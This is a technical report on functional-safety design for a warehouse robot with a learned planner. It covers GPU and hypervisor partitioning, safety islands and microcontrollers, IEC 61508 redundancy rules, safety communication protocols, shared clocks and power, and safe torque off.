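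The design includes a separate safety partition, the Safe IO Cell, which directly controls the motor-enable signals, brakes and emergency-stop circuits. It stops the arm if the controller fails to send its regular signals or a command exceeds set limits, and an operator must then approve a restart. This is better than isolating only the controller, because the Safe IO Cell can stop the arm even if the controller hangs.

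The partitions still have to exchange data, and isolation does not stop a harmful value from arriving through a permitted channel. Each message between partitions carries a checksum, a sequence number and a timestamp, so the receiver can reject damaged, repeated or old data. Yen and colleagues point out that robot installers often adjust force limits and motor settings, which can affect safety directly. A force limit set too high would pass all three checks, so the software must also test whether the value is within the allowed range. The researchers have not yet injected faults to measure how many errors these checks catch.

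### When the monitor needs the graphics processor

A laser scanner's distance rule runs easily on a processor core, but a trained person detector usually needs the graphics processor (GPU), where the planner's network also runs. The detector and the network can take turns on the GPU or each use part of it.

Taking turns works only if the monitor can interrupt the planner, which some AI accelerators do not allow. In *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026), Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues describe an AMD chip whose AI cores always finish a task before starting another. A critical task may have to wait for a less critical one to finish, so the designer has to include the longest such wait in the deadline or reserve cores for critical work.

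NVIDIA GPUs offer two ways to divide their streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that do the calculations. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions the GPU in hardware and gives each partition its own SMs and memory resources. Green Contexts, a software feature, reserve SMs for a program but leave the memory shared.

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested both with pairs of image classifiers. One classifier ran at the highest rate it could sustain alone in its partition. The researchers gradually raised the other's rate and counted how often the first failed to finish an image in time.

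On an A100, a large data-centre GPU, MIG kept the number of late results close to zero for a medium-sized network. With a large network, some results were late when the second classifier ran fast, so even hardware partitions did not completely isolate the two classifiers. MIG partitions also can't change size while in use, which is inconvenient for ordinary computing but makes a monitor's timing easier to analyse.

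The results on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, show a different kind of dependence, through shared power. Green Contexts gave each classifier four of the eight SMs, but the first classifier still often finished late. With both halves of the GPU busy, the board approached its power limit of about 20 watts and cut the GPU's clock to roughly half its maximum speed, so one program slowed the other.

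Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the Jetson AGX Orin, which has the same chip architecture but a higher power limit. Each classifier again had four SMs and ran at the Nano's maximum clock speed, and almost no results were late. A designer should therefore test the monitor with the planner at full load, in the hottest conditions the robot will face, or fix the clock at a speed the board can always sustain.

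Splitting the GPU also slows the planner, even when the monitor's half is idle. With half of the Nano's SMs, the largest network processed 18 images per second instead of 33.

MIG reached robot computers in 2026, when NVIDIA added it to Jetson Thor with JetPack 7.2. It divides the GPU into partitions of 12 and 8 SMs, and NVIDIA suggests using the smaller one for work such as control, perception or safety. NVIDIA says each partition has its own computing power, cache and memory bandwidth. *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a user's test, notes that both partitions still use the same main memory. A designer would need to test the bandwidth claim while the planner's GPU partition and processor cores are both using that memory heavily.

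In NVIDIA's setup guide, *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, an administrator creates both partitions from one Linux system. If that is the planner's system, a fault or a mistaken command there could presumably remove the monitor's partition. The guide lists 6 SMs for the smaller partition, not 8, so a designer should check the number on the board before calculating the monitor's response time.

Virtual machines can also share a GPU through a common server program. NVIDIA's *Virtualization Concepts* describes such a server in the company's software for cars. Each virtual machine has a driver that sends its GPU requests to the server. A fault in the server could therefore stop the monitor's person detector and the planner's network at once.

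A monitor that does not need the GPU avoids these problems. If it has to recognise people, its network could run on another accelerator on the same chip. NVIDIA lists the GPU and a separate vision accelerator as one pair that designers can use for redundancy on its Thor chip. The accelerator would still share main memory with the GPU, and two similar networks could still miss the same people.

### Linux and QNX on NVIDIA IGX Thor

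NVIDIA's IGX Thor, an industrial computer for robots with 14 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, can run the planner and the monitor together. NVIDIA's hypervisor divides the computer into two virtual machines. One runs Linux for the AI and application software, and the other runs QNX, a real-time operating system, for the safety functions. This arrangement was available for early access when NVIDIA announced it in 2026. A variant that is cheaper to build could use Linux alone, which NVIDIA also supports, but the monitor would then have to run outside the main processor cores, for example on the chip's separate safety processors.

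QNX keeps drivers, file systems and network software outside its core, so a failure in one of them need not stop the rest. According to QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics*, the safety version of the operating system is certified up to SIL 3. NVIDIA's safety brief for IGX describes the main chip as compatible with SIL 2 for random hardware failures. A single monitor in the QNX machine therefore doesn't qualify for SIL 3 just because its operating system does. SIL 2 may still be enough for many robot safety functions.

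QNX also promises response times that stay within fixed bounds "under any system load". The operating system can control which of its own tasks runs first, but those tasks share the memory controller with Linux and the GPU, so whether the promise holds for the whole robot depends on the hypervisor and the chip.

NVIDIA lists several protections against interference, including an IOMMU and firewalls on the chip's internal network, which block forbidden accesses, and a watchdog that detects when the GPU hangs. These protections do not by themselves limit how much memory traffic the planner creates through permitted accesses. Before relying on the arrangement, a robot maker should ask for the longest delay measured in the QNX machine while Linux and the GPU load the memory as heavily as they can.

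### Faults that partitioning leaves in place

The hypervisor is a shared element, so a crash in it can stop the planner and the monitor together. The planner may also gain access to the monitor's memory if the hypervisor writes a wrong entry in a second-stage page table or if someone misconfigures the partitions. The hypervisor and its configuration therefore have to meet the monitor's safety level.

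Static partitioning makes this more manageable, because the hypervisor does little once the partitions are running and can be fairly small. Start-up still needs attention. Jailhouse, for example, takes control only after Linux has started, so the monitor depends on Linux until its partition is in place. The drives should stay disabled until then.

A hypervisor cannot protect against failures of the chip it runs on. Both virtual machines use the same memory controller and internal network, so a defect in the controller or the network can delay or corrupt data for both machines. IGX Thor has error-correcting memory, built-in self-tests, and monitors for temperature, voltage and clock speed. These can detect many such faults, but detection helps only if a component that still works can stop the robot.

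The monitor and the planner also share a power supply and a clock. A voltage dip can restart every core at once, regardless of which virtual machine each core is running. The monitor's software cannot detect that the clock is slow without a second clock to compare it with.

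## Safety islands and separate safety microcontrollers

When the main processor fails, another component has to stop the warehouse robot. That component can be a safety island, which is a block of processors on the same SoC with its own power and clock, or a safety microcontroller, which is a separate small chip on the circuit board.

### How an island detects its own faults

Safety islands commonly use lockstep, in which two identical processor cores run the same program on the same data and a circuit compares their outputs on every clock cycle. If a fault changes a value in one core, the outputs soon differ and the circuit raises an alarm. The circuit can't determine which core is right, so the usual response is to stop or restart. Designers often run the second core a few cycles behind the first, so that a brief voltage dip affects them at different points in the program and is less likely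 to cause the same error in both.

Lockstep does not detect a software bug or a wrong input, because both cores then produce the same wrong output.

Memory needs separate protection because radiation can flip stored bits without damaging the chip. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each value so the hardware can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018) cites an IEC 61508 figure of 1,000 bit flips per billion hours for each megabyte. Without correction, three megabytes would have about three errors per million hours. That is 30 times the dangerous failure rate that SIL 3 allows for a whole safety function, although many errors would be harmless.

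NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the island on Orin, the generation before Thor. The island has four lockstep pairs of Arm Cortex-R52 cores, three megabytes of shared memory, and its own voltage supply and clock crystal. Firewalls block unwanted access from the rest of the chip. Because its clock is separate, the island can detect when the main processor's clock is running slowly.

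### From a chip fault to a safe stop

NVIDIA's IGX Thor combines an island with an external safety microcontroller. The most detailed public account of how the two communicate is for the automotive version of Thor, in NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps*, and NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting* gives the first steps for Orin. Together they describe this sequence:

1. A checking circuit on the main chip detects a hardware fault and reports it to the island's Hardware Safety Manager.
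2. The manager interrupts one of the island's cores.
3. The island reports the fault to the microcontroller through an error pin and a serial link.
4. The microcontroller checks the pin every millisecond and exchanges messages with the island every 10 milliseconds.
5. If the fault is critical, the microcontroller's error handler starts the move to a safe state.

While the chip is healthy, the signal on the error pin keeps switching between high and low. A broken wire or a failed safety island stops the switching, so the microcontroller can detect those faults too. If a steady level meant "healthy", a pin stuck at that level would hide every later fault.

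A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers only 1.6 centimetres in the 10 milliseconds between messages. Detecting the original fault and stopping the motors may take much longer, and the protective distance has to allow for both.

The robot maker has to provide the final connection, from the microcontroller to the drives. According to NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*, the microcontroller on the earlier IGX Orin is always on and directly controls the main chip's power pins. But switching off the main chip may not stop the wheels, because a drive may keep following its last command. The microcontroller therefore needs its own connection to safe torque off (STO).

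The manuals also describe two weaknesses in error reporting. On Orin, the reporting for two types of storage connection can hold only one error at a time, so the system may drop a critical error that occurs just after a minor one. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from those connections as critical. On the automotive Thor, an uncorrectable error in the main memory triggers a hard reset of the chip. The microcontroller stops exchanging messages with the island during the reset, presumably because the island is unavailable. If so, a fault in the main memory can interrupt a safety function on the island even though the island has separate power and a separate clock. The microcontroller has to keep the robot stopped until the island is running again.

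### What the ratings cover

For random hardware failures, NVIDIA describes the Thor chip as compatible with SIL 2 and its safety island as compatible with SIL 3. It also describes the chip's development process, which addresses systematic faults, as compatible with SIL 3. These are the manufacturer's ratings for components, so the robot maker still needs an assessment of the complete safety function.

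The SIL 3 limit of one dangerous failure per ten million hours also applies to the complete function, including the sensor, logic and drive, so the logic can use only part of that allowance. If the function also needs the main processor, for example to detect people, the island's SIL 3 rating does not cover the work done on that processor.

Not every version includes the external microcontroller. NVIDIA lists only the safety island for the IGX T5000, the module that a robot maker would build into its own circuit board. The T7000 board kit and the two developer kits appear to include both. A team that tests a safety function on a developer kit could therefore lose the microcontroller when it moves to the bare module, unless it adds one to its own board.

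Adding a safety microcontroller takes some work. In the forum thread *Request for NVIDIA IGX T5000 Safety MCU Reference Design Files*, a developer planned to use a Renesas microcontroller with the T5000 but could not find the reference design that NVIDIA's guide mentions. The developer also found that the recommended power chip's voltages did not fully match the guide. NVIDIA replied that access to the files needed approval.

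### What the island and the main processor still share

The table lists the main things an island shares with the processor beside it, and what an external microcontroller changes.

| Shared element | How it can affect both | Effect of an external microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon and package | A crack or short circuit damages both | Removes the shared part |
| Heat | A failed fan lets the whole chip overheat | Reduces the risk, but both chips may share an enclosure |
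| Board supply | The supply that feeds both power rails fails | Removes the shared part only if it has a separate supply |
| Start-up software | The main chip's bootloader loads damaged island firmware | Removes the shared part if it starts from its own memory |
| Design tools and methods | One design error affects both | Reduces the risk, especially if another company designed the chip |
| Detections | The perception model misses a worker | Changes nothing if it uses the same detections |

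The Orin island has no permanent memory of its own, so it depends on the main chip's bootloader to load its program at every start-up. The drives should stay disabled until the microcontroller has confirmed that the island is running the right program.

Using a microcontroller from a second manufacturer does not guarantee separate software. The microcontroller on NVIDIA's automotive Thor board is a Renesas part, according to NVIDIA's *SoC UART Access*. On IGX, however, NVIDIA supplies reference firmware for both the safety island and the microcontroller. If a robot maker uses both pieces of firmware, a mistake in NVIDIA's error-handling specification could affect both chips.

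### IEC 61508's rules for redundancy on one chip

A designer might want to put both channels of a safety function on one chip. Annex E of Part 2 in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allows this under certain conditions. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), from the research institute of the German accident insurers, lists the main ones:

- The channels occupy physically separate blocks, with a minimum distance between them.
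- The power supply must not let one channel disturb the other, for example because each block has its own.
- Each channel's self-tests detect at least 60% of dangerous faults, and respond if a defect heats the chip.
- The supply lines follow symmetrical routes, and the connections between blocks do not cross.

Meany (2016), in *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits Used in Variable Speed Drives*, gives the minimum distance as ten times the smallest feature spacing that the manufacturing process allows. This is still microscopic, so it helps against a local short circuit but not overheating.

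Annex E also requires an estimated beta factor below 25% for the two channels, according to Analog Devices. The tables in Part 6 typically give 1%, 5% or 10% for separate hardware. A second channel can improve reliability by a factor of at most about 1/β, so a chip that barely meets the limit gains only a factor of four. IFA says that the standard rules out on-chip redundancy for particularly high risks.

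Putting both channels of a safety function on one chip reduces the total number of failures, and so the number of repairs, but it may give less protection, because a two-channel function fails mainly when both channels fail together. In Analog Devices' example, two chips with 500,000 transistors each have a combined failure rate of 140 per billion hours, while one chip with a million transistors has a rate of 80. If the single chip holds two equal channels with a β of 25%, they fail together about 10 times per billion hours (25% of each channel's 40). Two separate chips would fail together about 7 times with a β of 10% (10% of 70), and about 1.4 times with a β of 2%.

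The annex covers only digital circuits and identical channels. It gives no rules for two different processors on one chip, such as a safety island and a main processor, or for a circuit and the on-chip test that checks it. Meany argues that the full requirements may be excessive for blocks that differ from each other, because heat or a supply fault is less likely to affect them in the same way at the same time. This is plausible for small disturbances, but a complete loss of power stops both blocks. According to Analog Devices, some assessors insist on placing the watchdog and the supply monitor outside the chip.

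According to the 2012 edition of ISO 13849-2, as quoted by Meany, it is "highly unlikely" that a single chip can provide the multichannel functions needed for categories 2, 3 or 4 unless it satisfies Annex E.

Part 2-1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 replaces these rules. exida says the new part has over 100 pages, compared with about 27 pages on semiconductors spread across the 2010 edition. It includes a new method for analysing on-chip redundancy, extends the design measures to analogue and mixed-signal chips, and clarifies the restrictions on using standard chips in safety systems. A robot maker choosing a chip now should ask which edition the manufacturer's analysis follows.

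### Three ways to place two safety channels

Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes three layouts, each with at least two chips, for robots that must keep their safety function after any single fault. In the table, the learned planner and the second layout's integrated channel are both assumed to run on the central compute processor.

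| Layout | First channel | Second channel | If the planner's chip fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two external controllers | A separate controller | Another separate controller | Both channels remain |
| One integrated, one external | Part of the compute processor | A separate controller | The second channel remains |
| Two integrated | Part of the compute processor | Part of the communication processor | The second channel remains |

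The first layout needs the most hardware, but engineers can update or replace the planner's chip without changing either safety controller. In the third layout, both channels share a chip with ordinary software, so the designer has to demonstrate freedom from interference twice.

Texas Instruments sells chips for the third layout, which integrates both channels, and presents it as the cheapest and most compact. Its *Processor-level integration for industrial robots* (2022) combines two product families. The DRA82x, used for computing, has an island with lockstep Cortex-R5F cores, its own clock and power sources, and dedicated connections. The AM243x, used for communication and motor control, has one Cortex-M4F core that can work independently of the main part of the chip. Texas Instruments aims the AM243x at SIL 3 with tolerance of one fault, but only together with an external channel, so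 the design does not rely on a single chip.

NXP offers a separate safety processor to work alongside IGX Thor. USA Automation's *NXP and NVIDIA Collaborate on Robotics Safety* (2026) describes a "checker-doer" arrangement, where one part carries out the task and the other checks it.

IGX Thor with its external microcontroller resembles the second layout only if the microcontroller can carry out the safety function by itself. A microcontroller that only monitors the chip for faults won't stop the robot for a person when it detects no fault. To serve as a second channel, the microcontroller needs information about the person, such as the outputs of a laser scanner, and its own path to safe torque off (STO).

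### An independent decision based on shared detections

In NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety, the program that decides when to stop or slow the robot runs on the safety island, but it relies on detections from a neural network that runs on the main part of the system. If the network misses a crouching worker, the island receives no report of a person. Both lockstep cores process this input correctly and produce the same output, which lets the robot continue.

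The island therefore makes its own decision but still depends on the rest of the system for its input. Moving the decision from hardware that barely meets SIL 2 to hardware that meets SIL 3 would prevent about one dangerous failure per million hours, but it would prevent none of the 200 accidents caused by misread scenes in the earlier example.

Some monitors need so little computing power that they can run entirely on an island. NVIDIA rates the Thor island at up to 12,000 DMIPS, a benchmark score equivalent to roughly 12 billion simple instructions per second. The table compares this with rough estimates of what four monitors need.

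| Monitor | Instructions per check | Checks per second | Share of the island's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed limit | 200 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| Arm position limit | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| Laser scan compared with a protective zone | 20,000 | 40 | 0.007% |
| Small neural network that detects people | 10 billion | 10 | 830% |

If the island did nothing else, it would take about 0.8 seconds to run the network on each image, and a person could walk 1.3 metres in that time. Vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, could shorten this, but the networks in current robots are often much larger than the one in the table. NVIDIA rates the whole Thor chip at up to 2,070 trillion operations per second. That rating counts very simple operations on four-bit numbers, so it is not directly comparable with the island's speed, but the gap is large enough to explain why the network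 runs on the main processor.

Memory is another limit. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 megabytes, twice the shared memory of the Orin island. The island can fetch data in pieces from the main memory, but it then depends on that memory too.

The three small monitors are independent only if their measurements are too. The Orin island has two controllers for CAN, a network common in vehicles and machines, so a wheel-speed sensor could connect directly to the island. If the readings pass through the main processor, the designer can treat that processor as a black channel and have the sensor and the island check each message. NVIDIA's Edge Safety Link supports protocols for this.

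This method does not work for detections, because the main processor creates them. A checksum can show that the message "no person" arrived unchanged, but not that the aisle is empty. NVIDIA's safety protocol for transmitting camera data has the same limit, because it only protects the images on their way to the network.

### Whether two engines on one chip can check each other

For functions too large for the island, NVIDIA proposes pairing different processing engines on the Thor chip. It lists the GPU with the main processor cores, the GPU with the vision accelerator, and the main cores with the island's cores. A designer could run a person detector on both the GPU and the vision accelerator, and have the island stop the robot when the two results disagree.

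The accelerator seems fast enough for this. RidgeRun's *SoM Overview to NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor* gives it a peak of 2,488 billion multiply-and-add steps per second on eight-bit numbers. The small network in the table needs about five billion such steps per image, which would take two milliseconds at that peak. Real programs run well below the peak, but the accelerator would have to run much further below it to be as slow as the island.

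Comparing the outputs of two engines can detect a hardware fault in either engine, and perhaps an error in one engine's driver software. The comparison needs some tolerance, because the engines may round numbers differently and place the same person a few centimetres apart. Too wide a tolerance hides real faults, and too narrow a tolerance makes the robot stop needlessly.

A pair of networks on different engines of one chip gives much less protection against failing to detect people, because even two different networks make many of the same mistakes. Annex E has no rules for different engines on one chip, so the designer also has to convince an assessor that the engines' hardware is independent enough.

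The second engine might be more useful if it calculated distances from the stereo images and reported anything close to the robot's path, whether or not it looked like a person. This might catch a crouching worker whom the GPU's network does not recognise, but it could also cause more false stops. It would still fail if dirt covered the lenses, whereas a laser scanner connected to the external microcontroller could stop the robot without the cameras or the Thor chip.

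## Shared buses, clocks and power supplies

A safety controller can send a stop command to the warehouse robot's drives through a separate wire to the safe torque off (STO) input on each drive. It can also send safety messages over the network that already carries the planner's commands, using the black channel method. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the general part of IEC 61784-3, defines a black channel as a communication system with at least one element that lacks evidence of design or validation to IEC 61508. Designers assume this network can lose, delay or alter any message, so they make the safety devices at both ends detect these errors. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the third edition of IEC 61508 brings the method into the main standard.

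IEC 61784-3 covers a family of such protocols. Three that robot makers use are FSoE (FailSafe over EtherCAT), PROFIsafe and CIP Safety, each belonging to a different group of industrial networks. NVIDIA says developers can build any of the three on its Edge Safety Link.

### How the endpoints detect errors

The safety controller doesn't send a single "stop" message and hope that it arrives. It sends the drive a steady stream of messages, each of which allows or forbids motion. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how PROFIsafe protects them:

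1. The controller writes "motion allowed" into a safety message and calculates a 32-bit checksum.
2. The calculation includes a counter value that the controller never transmits. The controller and the drive generate the same series of values separately, starting from an identifier unique to their connection.
3. The safety message travels inside an ordinary network message, through ordinary switches.
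4. The drive repeats the calculation with its own counter value. If the message is damaged, repeated or meant for another drive, the checksums almost certainly differ.
5. Each valid new message restarts a timer in the drive. If the timer runs out, the drive stops the motor.

PROFIsafe uses a 32-bit counter because switches can store old messages and release them later. A counter that alternated between 0 and 1 would detect a simple repetition, but half of those old messages would match it.

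The table follows the matching of errors to remedies in OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of the specification for a similar protocol.

| Error | Example on the robot | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A switch drops a message that forbids motion | Counter, timeout |
| Repetition | A switch resends an old "motion allowed" | Counter, timeout |
| Wrong order | An older message overtakes a newer one | Counter |
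| Insertion | An extra message appears from a buffer | Counter |
| Delay | Camera traffic holds up the message | Timeout |
| Corruption | Motor interference changes a bit | Checksum |
| Wrong address | The left wheel's message reaches the right drive | Identifier |
| Masquerade | The drive takes a planner message for a safety message | Identifier, counter, checksum |

The 2026 draft of ISO 13849-2 lists the same eight errors in a new table and allows no fault exclusions for them. A designer therefore can't leave one out of the analysis by arguing that the cable is short or the switch is reliable.

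A timer shows how long ago the last message arrived, but not how old its content is. If a switch holds every message for half a second, messages still arrive at regular intervals and the timer never runs out. The CIP Safety protocol, described in ODVA's *CIP Safety*, solves this with time stamps. The sender requests the receiver's clock reading, stores the difference between the two clocks and uses it in every time stamp. The receiver can then calculate each message's age and discard old ones. The devices repeat the comparison regularly because their clocks drift.

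ODVA considers this method superior to timers, but FSoE can also limit a message's age because it times the round trip. According to EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019), the controller starts a timer when it sends a message and sends the next one only after a valid reply. Messages therefore can't pile up in a switch, and a half-second delay makes the timer expire if its limit is shorter than that.

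### The 1% allotted to communication

IEC 61784-3 recommends that communication account for no more than 1% of the failure rate allowed for the safety function. This limit is one undetected dangerous error per billion hours for SIL 3 and one per 100 million hours for SIL 2. *Communication PFH* (PS-cE, 2023), an expert's answer on the PROFINET forum, applies the 1% to each connection. Communication in a robot with one connection from scanner to controller and another from controller to drive could therefore account for up to 2%.

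OPC Foundation shows how a protocol can meet this target on an unreliable network. Its checksum misses at most 4 in 10 billion corrupted messages. The protocol also makes a safety function practically unusable if errors occur more often than a set limit, such as once an hour. The rate of undetected errors in a working system is therefore at most:

1 error per hour × 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

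This is less than half the SIL 3 allowance of 10⁻⁹. The calculation doesn't need a failure rate for the switch or the cable, because a bad network stops the robot too often to stay in service.

The devices at each end still need their own protection because PROFIsafe, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, protects against transmission errors but not against errors inside the safety devices. In a typical FSoE device, two controllers both run the safety protocol and share one ordinary network interface. If a designer instead ran the protocol as a program in the planner's part of the SoC, a fault there could produce a wrong message with a valid counter and checksum.

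The identifiers also have to be unique. A robot maker might copy one configuration to every robot in a fleet, which is harmless while the networks are separate. If someone later connects two robots through a wireless link, one robot's "motion allowed" message could reach the other with the expected identifier. PROFIsafe requires a router between networks that use the same identifiers.

### Why lost messages usually do little harm

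If the warehouse robot's network fails, the planner's commands and the safety controller's messages both stop arriving. This is a common-cause failure, but the robot still stops because the timers in its drives run out. A fault in a shared camera, by contrast, often doesn't cause either system to stop the robot.

The timeout does lengthen the stopping time. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International adds up the longest normal delay of every part, then adds the largest extra delay that a fault in any one part could cause before its timer runs out. In the earlier example, the scanner took 80 milliseconds, the safety controller 20 and the arm 400. Suppose two network connections each take up to 10 milliseconds and have a timeout of 50, and no other part has a larger extra delay:

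80 + 10 + 20 + 10 + 400 + (50 − 10) = 560 milliseconds

A walking person covers about 10 cm in the additional 60 milliseconds, so the protective field has to grow by that much.

A short timeout keeps the protective field small but causes more needless stops when the planner's traffic is heavy. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that such stops may tempt workers to tamper with or remove a safety function. CIP Safety reduces needless stops by accepting a repeated transmission that arrives within the time limit. The designer can also give safety messages priority in the switches or put the cameras on another cable.

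Stopping on an error works only if stopping is safe. The ISO draft says the principle of removing energy doesn't apply where losing energy creates a hazard, such as a gripper dropping its load. If a legged robot falls when its motors lose torque, a broken cable is a dangerous failure, and the robot may need a second route for its messages.

### Camera images over Ethernet

A message can arrive intact and on time and still carry a wrong measurement, such as a distorted camera image.

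NVIDIA's Holoscan Sensor Bridge connects cameras and other sensors to a robot's computer. A programmable chip on the bridge receives the camera data and sends it over Ethernet, often directly into the GPU's memory. The bridge adds a frame number, time stamps and a checksum to each frame. NVIDIA also lists an end-to-end SIL 2 safety protocol, watermarking and camera-testing services, but doesn't explain in its announcement how the watermark works.

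| Check | What a correct result indicates | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frame number | No frame went missing after the bridge counted it | The camera sent the same picture twice |
| Time stamp | When the frame's first data reached the bridge | The camera held the picture before sending it |
| Checksum | The computer has the same data that the bridge received | The camera sent a distorted picture |
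| Watermark added by the image sensor | The frame came from that sensor and, if the mark changes, is new | The lens is dirty, or the camera points the wrong way |

The last row is an assumption about how a watermark could work. If the bridge added the watermark instead, the watermark could not be used to detect camera faults.

NVIDIA specifies that the bridge's chip counts the frames and records when each one arrives. If a camera freezes but keeps sending its last picture, each copy gets a new number, a new time and a valid checksum. The planner and the monitor would both accept the old picture as new.

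The bridge's checksum could help detect this fault in another way. Electronic noise makes successive frames from a working camera differ in at least a few pixels, so two identical checksums in a row suggest a frozen picture. The test can miss a frozen picture if the camera adds a changing number to the data, or give a false alarm if the whole picture is black or overexposed. Texas Instruments (2023) includes a similar check for its own camera processors, in which software compares pixels from frame to frame.

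The checksum detects damage on the network. According to NVIDIA, a 4K camera at 60 frames per second needs about 6.5 gigabits per second, so two cameras exceed the capacity of a 10-gigabit connection and the bridge drops data. The software has no information about the available bandwidth, so the developer has to prevent the overload. On computers where the main processor receives the data, lost packets can appear as white streaks in the picture, which could hide part of a worker from both the planner and the monitor.

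The monitor has to compare the checksums and reject the damaged frame. NVIDIA added software for this comparison in an April 2026 early-access release, more than a year after the bridge began to send checksums. If the monitor receives no good frame within its time limit, it can stop the robot, as a drive does when safety messages stop arriving.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also report rare distorted images from one camera model, with the cause still under investigation. If the distortion arises before the data reaches the bridge, the checksum will still match.

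### One wrong clock for both systems

The bridge and the computer synchronise their clocks with the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which distributes the time over the network. With suitable hardware, they agree to within a microsecond. The computer can then work out how old a frame is:

Calculated age = computer's time − time stamp

If the bridge's clock is 0.5 seconds ahead, a frame that is 0.6 seconds old appears to be 0.1 seconds old. A worker could have walked 80 cm in that missing half second. If the planner and the monitor both relied on these two clocks, they would accept the frame even when running on separate processors. The same clock error would affect the Halos software that uses time stamps to discard late camera events.

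NVIDIA's *Holoscan Sensor Bridge v2.0.0* documents a fault of this kind in an earlier version, though not an accident. At start-up, one program set the computer's clock from an outside source. A second program, which keeps the network card's clock matched to the computer's, didn't wait for this to finish. When the computer's time jumped, the second program corrected the network card's clock only gradually, so the bridge's time stamps could stay wrong for a very long time. Restarting the second program fixed this. In 2025, NVIDIA still called configuring the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) after start-up "very touchy and error-prone".

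A backward jump in the computer's clock is more dangerous than a forward one because it makes old frames look new, so a monitor that checks their age can accept them. After a forward jump, new frames look old and the monitor stops the robot.

A large backward jump in the monitor's clock is easy to detect because the timestamps on fresh frames then appear to be in the future. If frames normally arrive 50 milliseconds after capture and the monitor rejects any negative age, a clock error of more than 50 milliseconds makes normal frames fail the check. A smaller error can go unnoticed, but a person walks at most 8 cm in 50 milliseconds. The check is weaker if the frames also become late, since the delay can cancel out the clock error.

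Safety protocols avoid some of this dependence. CIP Safety compares the two devices' clocks directly, and FSoE times the round trip without a common time of day. If the safety controller's clock runs at half speed, its messages arrive half as often, and a drive with its own clock can time out.

### Shared power

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International allows ordinary and safety devices to use the same 24-volt supply. If the supply fails completely, the drives lose their enabling signal and the robot stops. Even after a fault, the supply must keep its voltage within limits that are safe for people. A voltage within those limits can still damage a circuit, so safety devices need protection against the highest voltage the supply could deliver.

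Partial faults are harder to handle. When the robot's motors accelerate with a heavy load, the battery voltage may dip far enough to cause errors in both the planner and the monitor without restarting either. A voltage supervisor, a small circuit with its own reference voltage, can detect the dip and switch off the outputs. It should also detect overvoltage, because a failed regulator can pass the full battery voltage to every chip it feeds.

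A small safety controller can get through a short dip on stored energy. A capacitor of capacitance C that discharges from voltage V₁ to V₂ can supply a load of power P for:

t = C × (V₁² − V₂²) / 2P

A 1,000-microfarad capacitor discharging from 24 to 12 volts can power a 2-watt controller for about 108 milliseconds, ignoring losses. A diode has to prevent the energy from flowing back to the rest of the robot. The same capacitor would power a 100-watt main computer for only about 2 milliseconds, so giving the monitor a separate reserve is much easier if it runs on a small chip.

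Several supplies can still fail together if they share a weakness. In July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard of the Forsmark 1 nuclear reactor in Sweden caused a voltage surge that disabled two of the reactor's four battery-backed power supplies. Two of the four emergency diesel generators then failed to connect because their controls depended on those supplies. All four battery-backed supplies had the same design, so the two that survived could have failed too. On a robot, two identical regulators on one battery would face the same risk.

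When power returns, the planner may restart before the safety controller and resend its last motion command. The drives should therefore stay disabled until the safety controller is ready, as at any other start-up.

### Soft errors in the draft of ISO 13849-2

The ISO draft has a new annex on soft errors, such as the bit flips that radiation causes in memory. It says these errors have local causes and are not expected to affect both channels in the same way, so designers typically leave them out of the common-cause part of the calculation. Even two identical channels give good protection against soft errors if they compare results, but a voltage dip can upset both channels at once.

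Soft errors still count towards each channel's own failure rate. In the draft's example, a microcontroller has 2 gigabytes of working memory, but the safety software occupies about 1 megabyte. If that megabyte has 100 soft errors per billion hours and half are assumed dangerous, they contribute 50 dangerous failures per billion hours. PL d allows up to 1,000 for the whole safety function.

Memory tests for permanent defects miss these errors because the memory cell still works. The draft recommends measures that act during operation, such as error-correcting memory or comparing channels.

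The draft's argument depends on the flipped bit belonging to only one channel. If the planner and the monitor read the same stored camera calibration, one flipped bit could change the measured distance for both. Separate copies would prevent this if each system checks its own copy and doesn't reload it from a damaged original.

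## Safe torque off and brakes as the last barrier

A stop takes effect in the warehouse robot's drives, whichever sensor or computer triggers it. Safe torque off (STO) prevents a motor from producing torque, and no command from the learned planner can override it. But STO does not brake the robot, and it does nothing until something triggers it.

### How a drive makes torque and how STO prevents it

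The robot's battery supplies direct current, which cannot by itself keep a three-phase motor turning. The drive therefore has six power transistors, two for each of the motor's three wires. In each pair, one transistor connects the wire to the positive side of the supply and the other connects it to the negative side. A microprocessor switches the transistors thousands of times a second in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field, which the motor follows. When the planner commands a higher speed, the microprocessor changes the pattern.

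STO blocks the signals between the microprocessor and the transistors. In a report on motor drives, DGUV describes a common design in which these signals pass through optocouplers, which transmit them as light. Without supply voltage, the optocouplers transmit nothing, whatever the microprocessor does. Some drives have separate shut-off paths for the three upper and three lower transistors. Current must pass through one upper and one lower transistor to turn the motor, so blocking either group is enough to prevent the drive from turning it.

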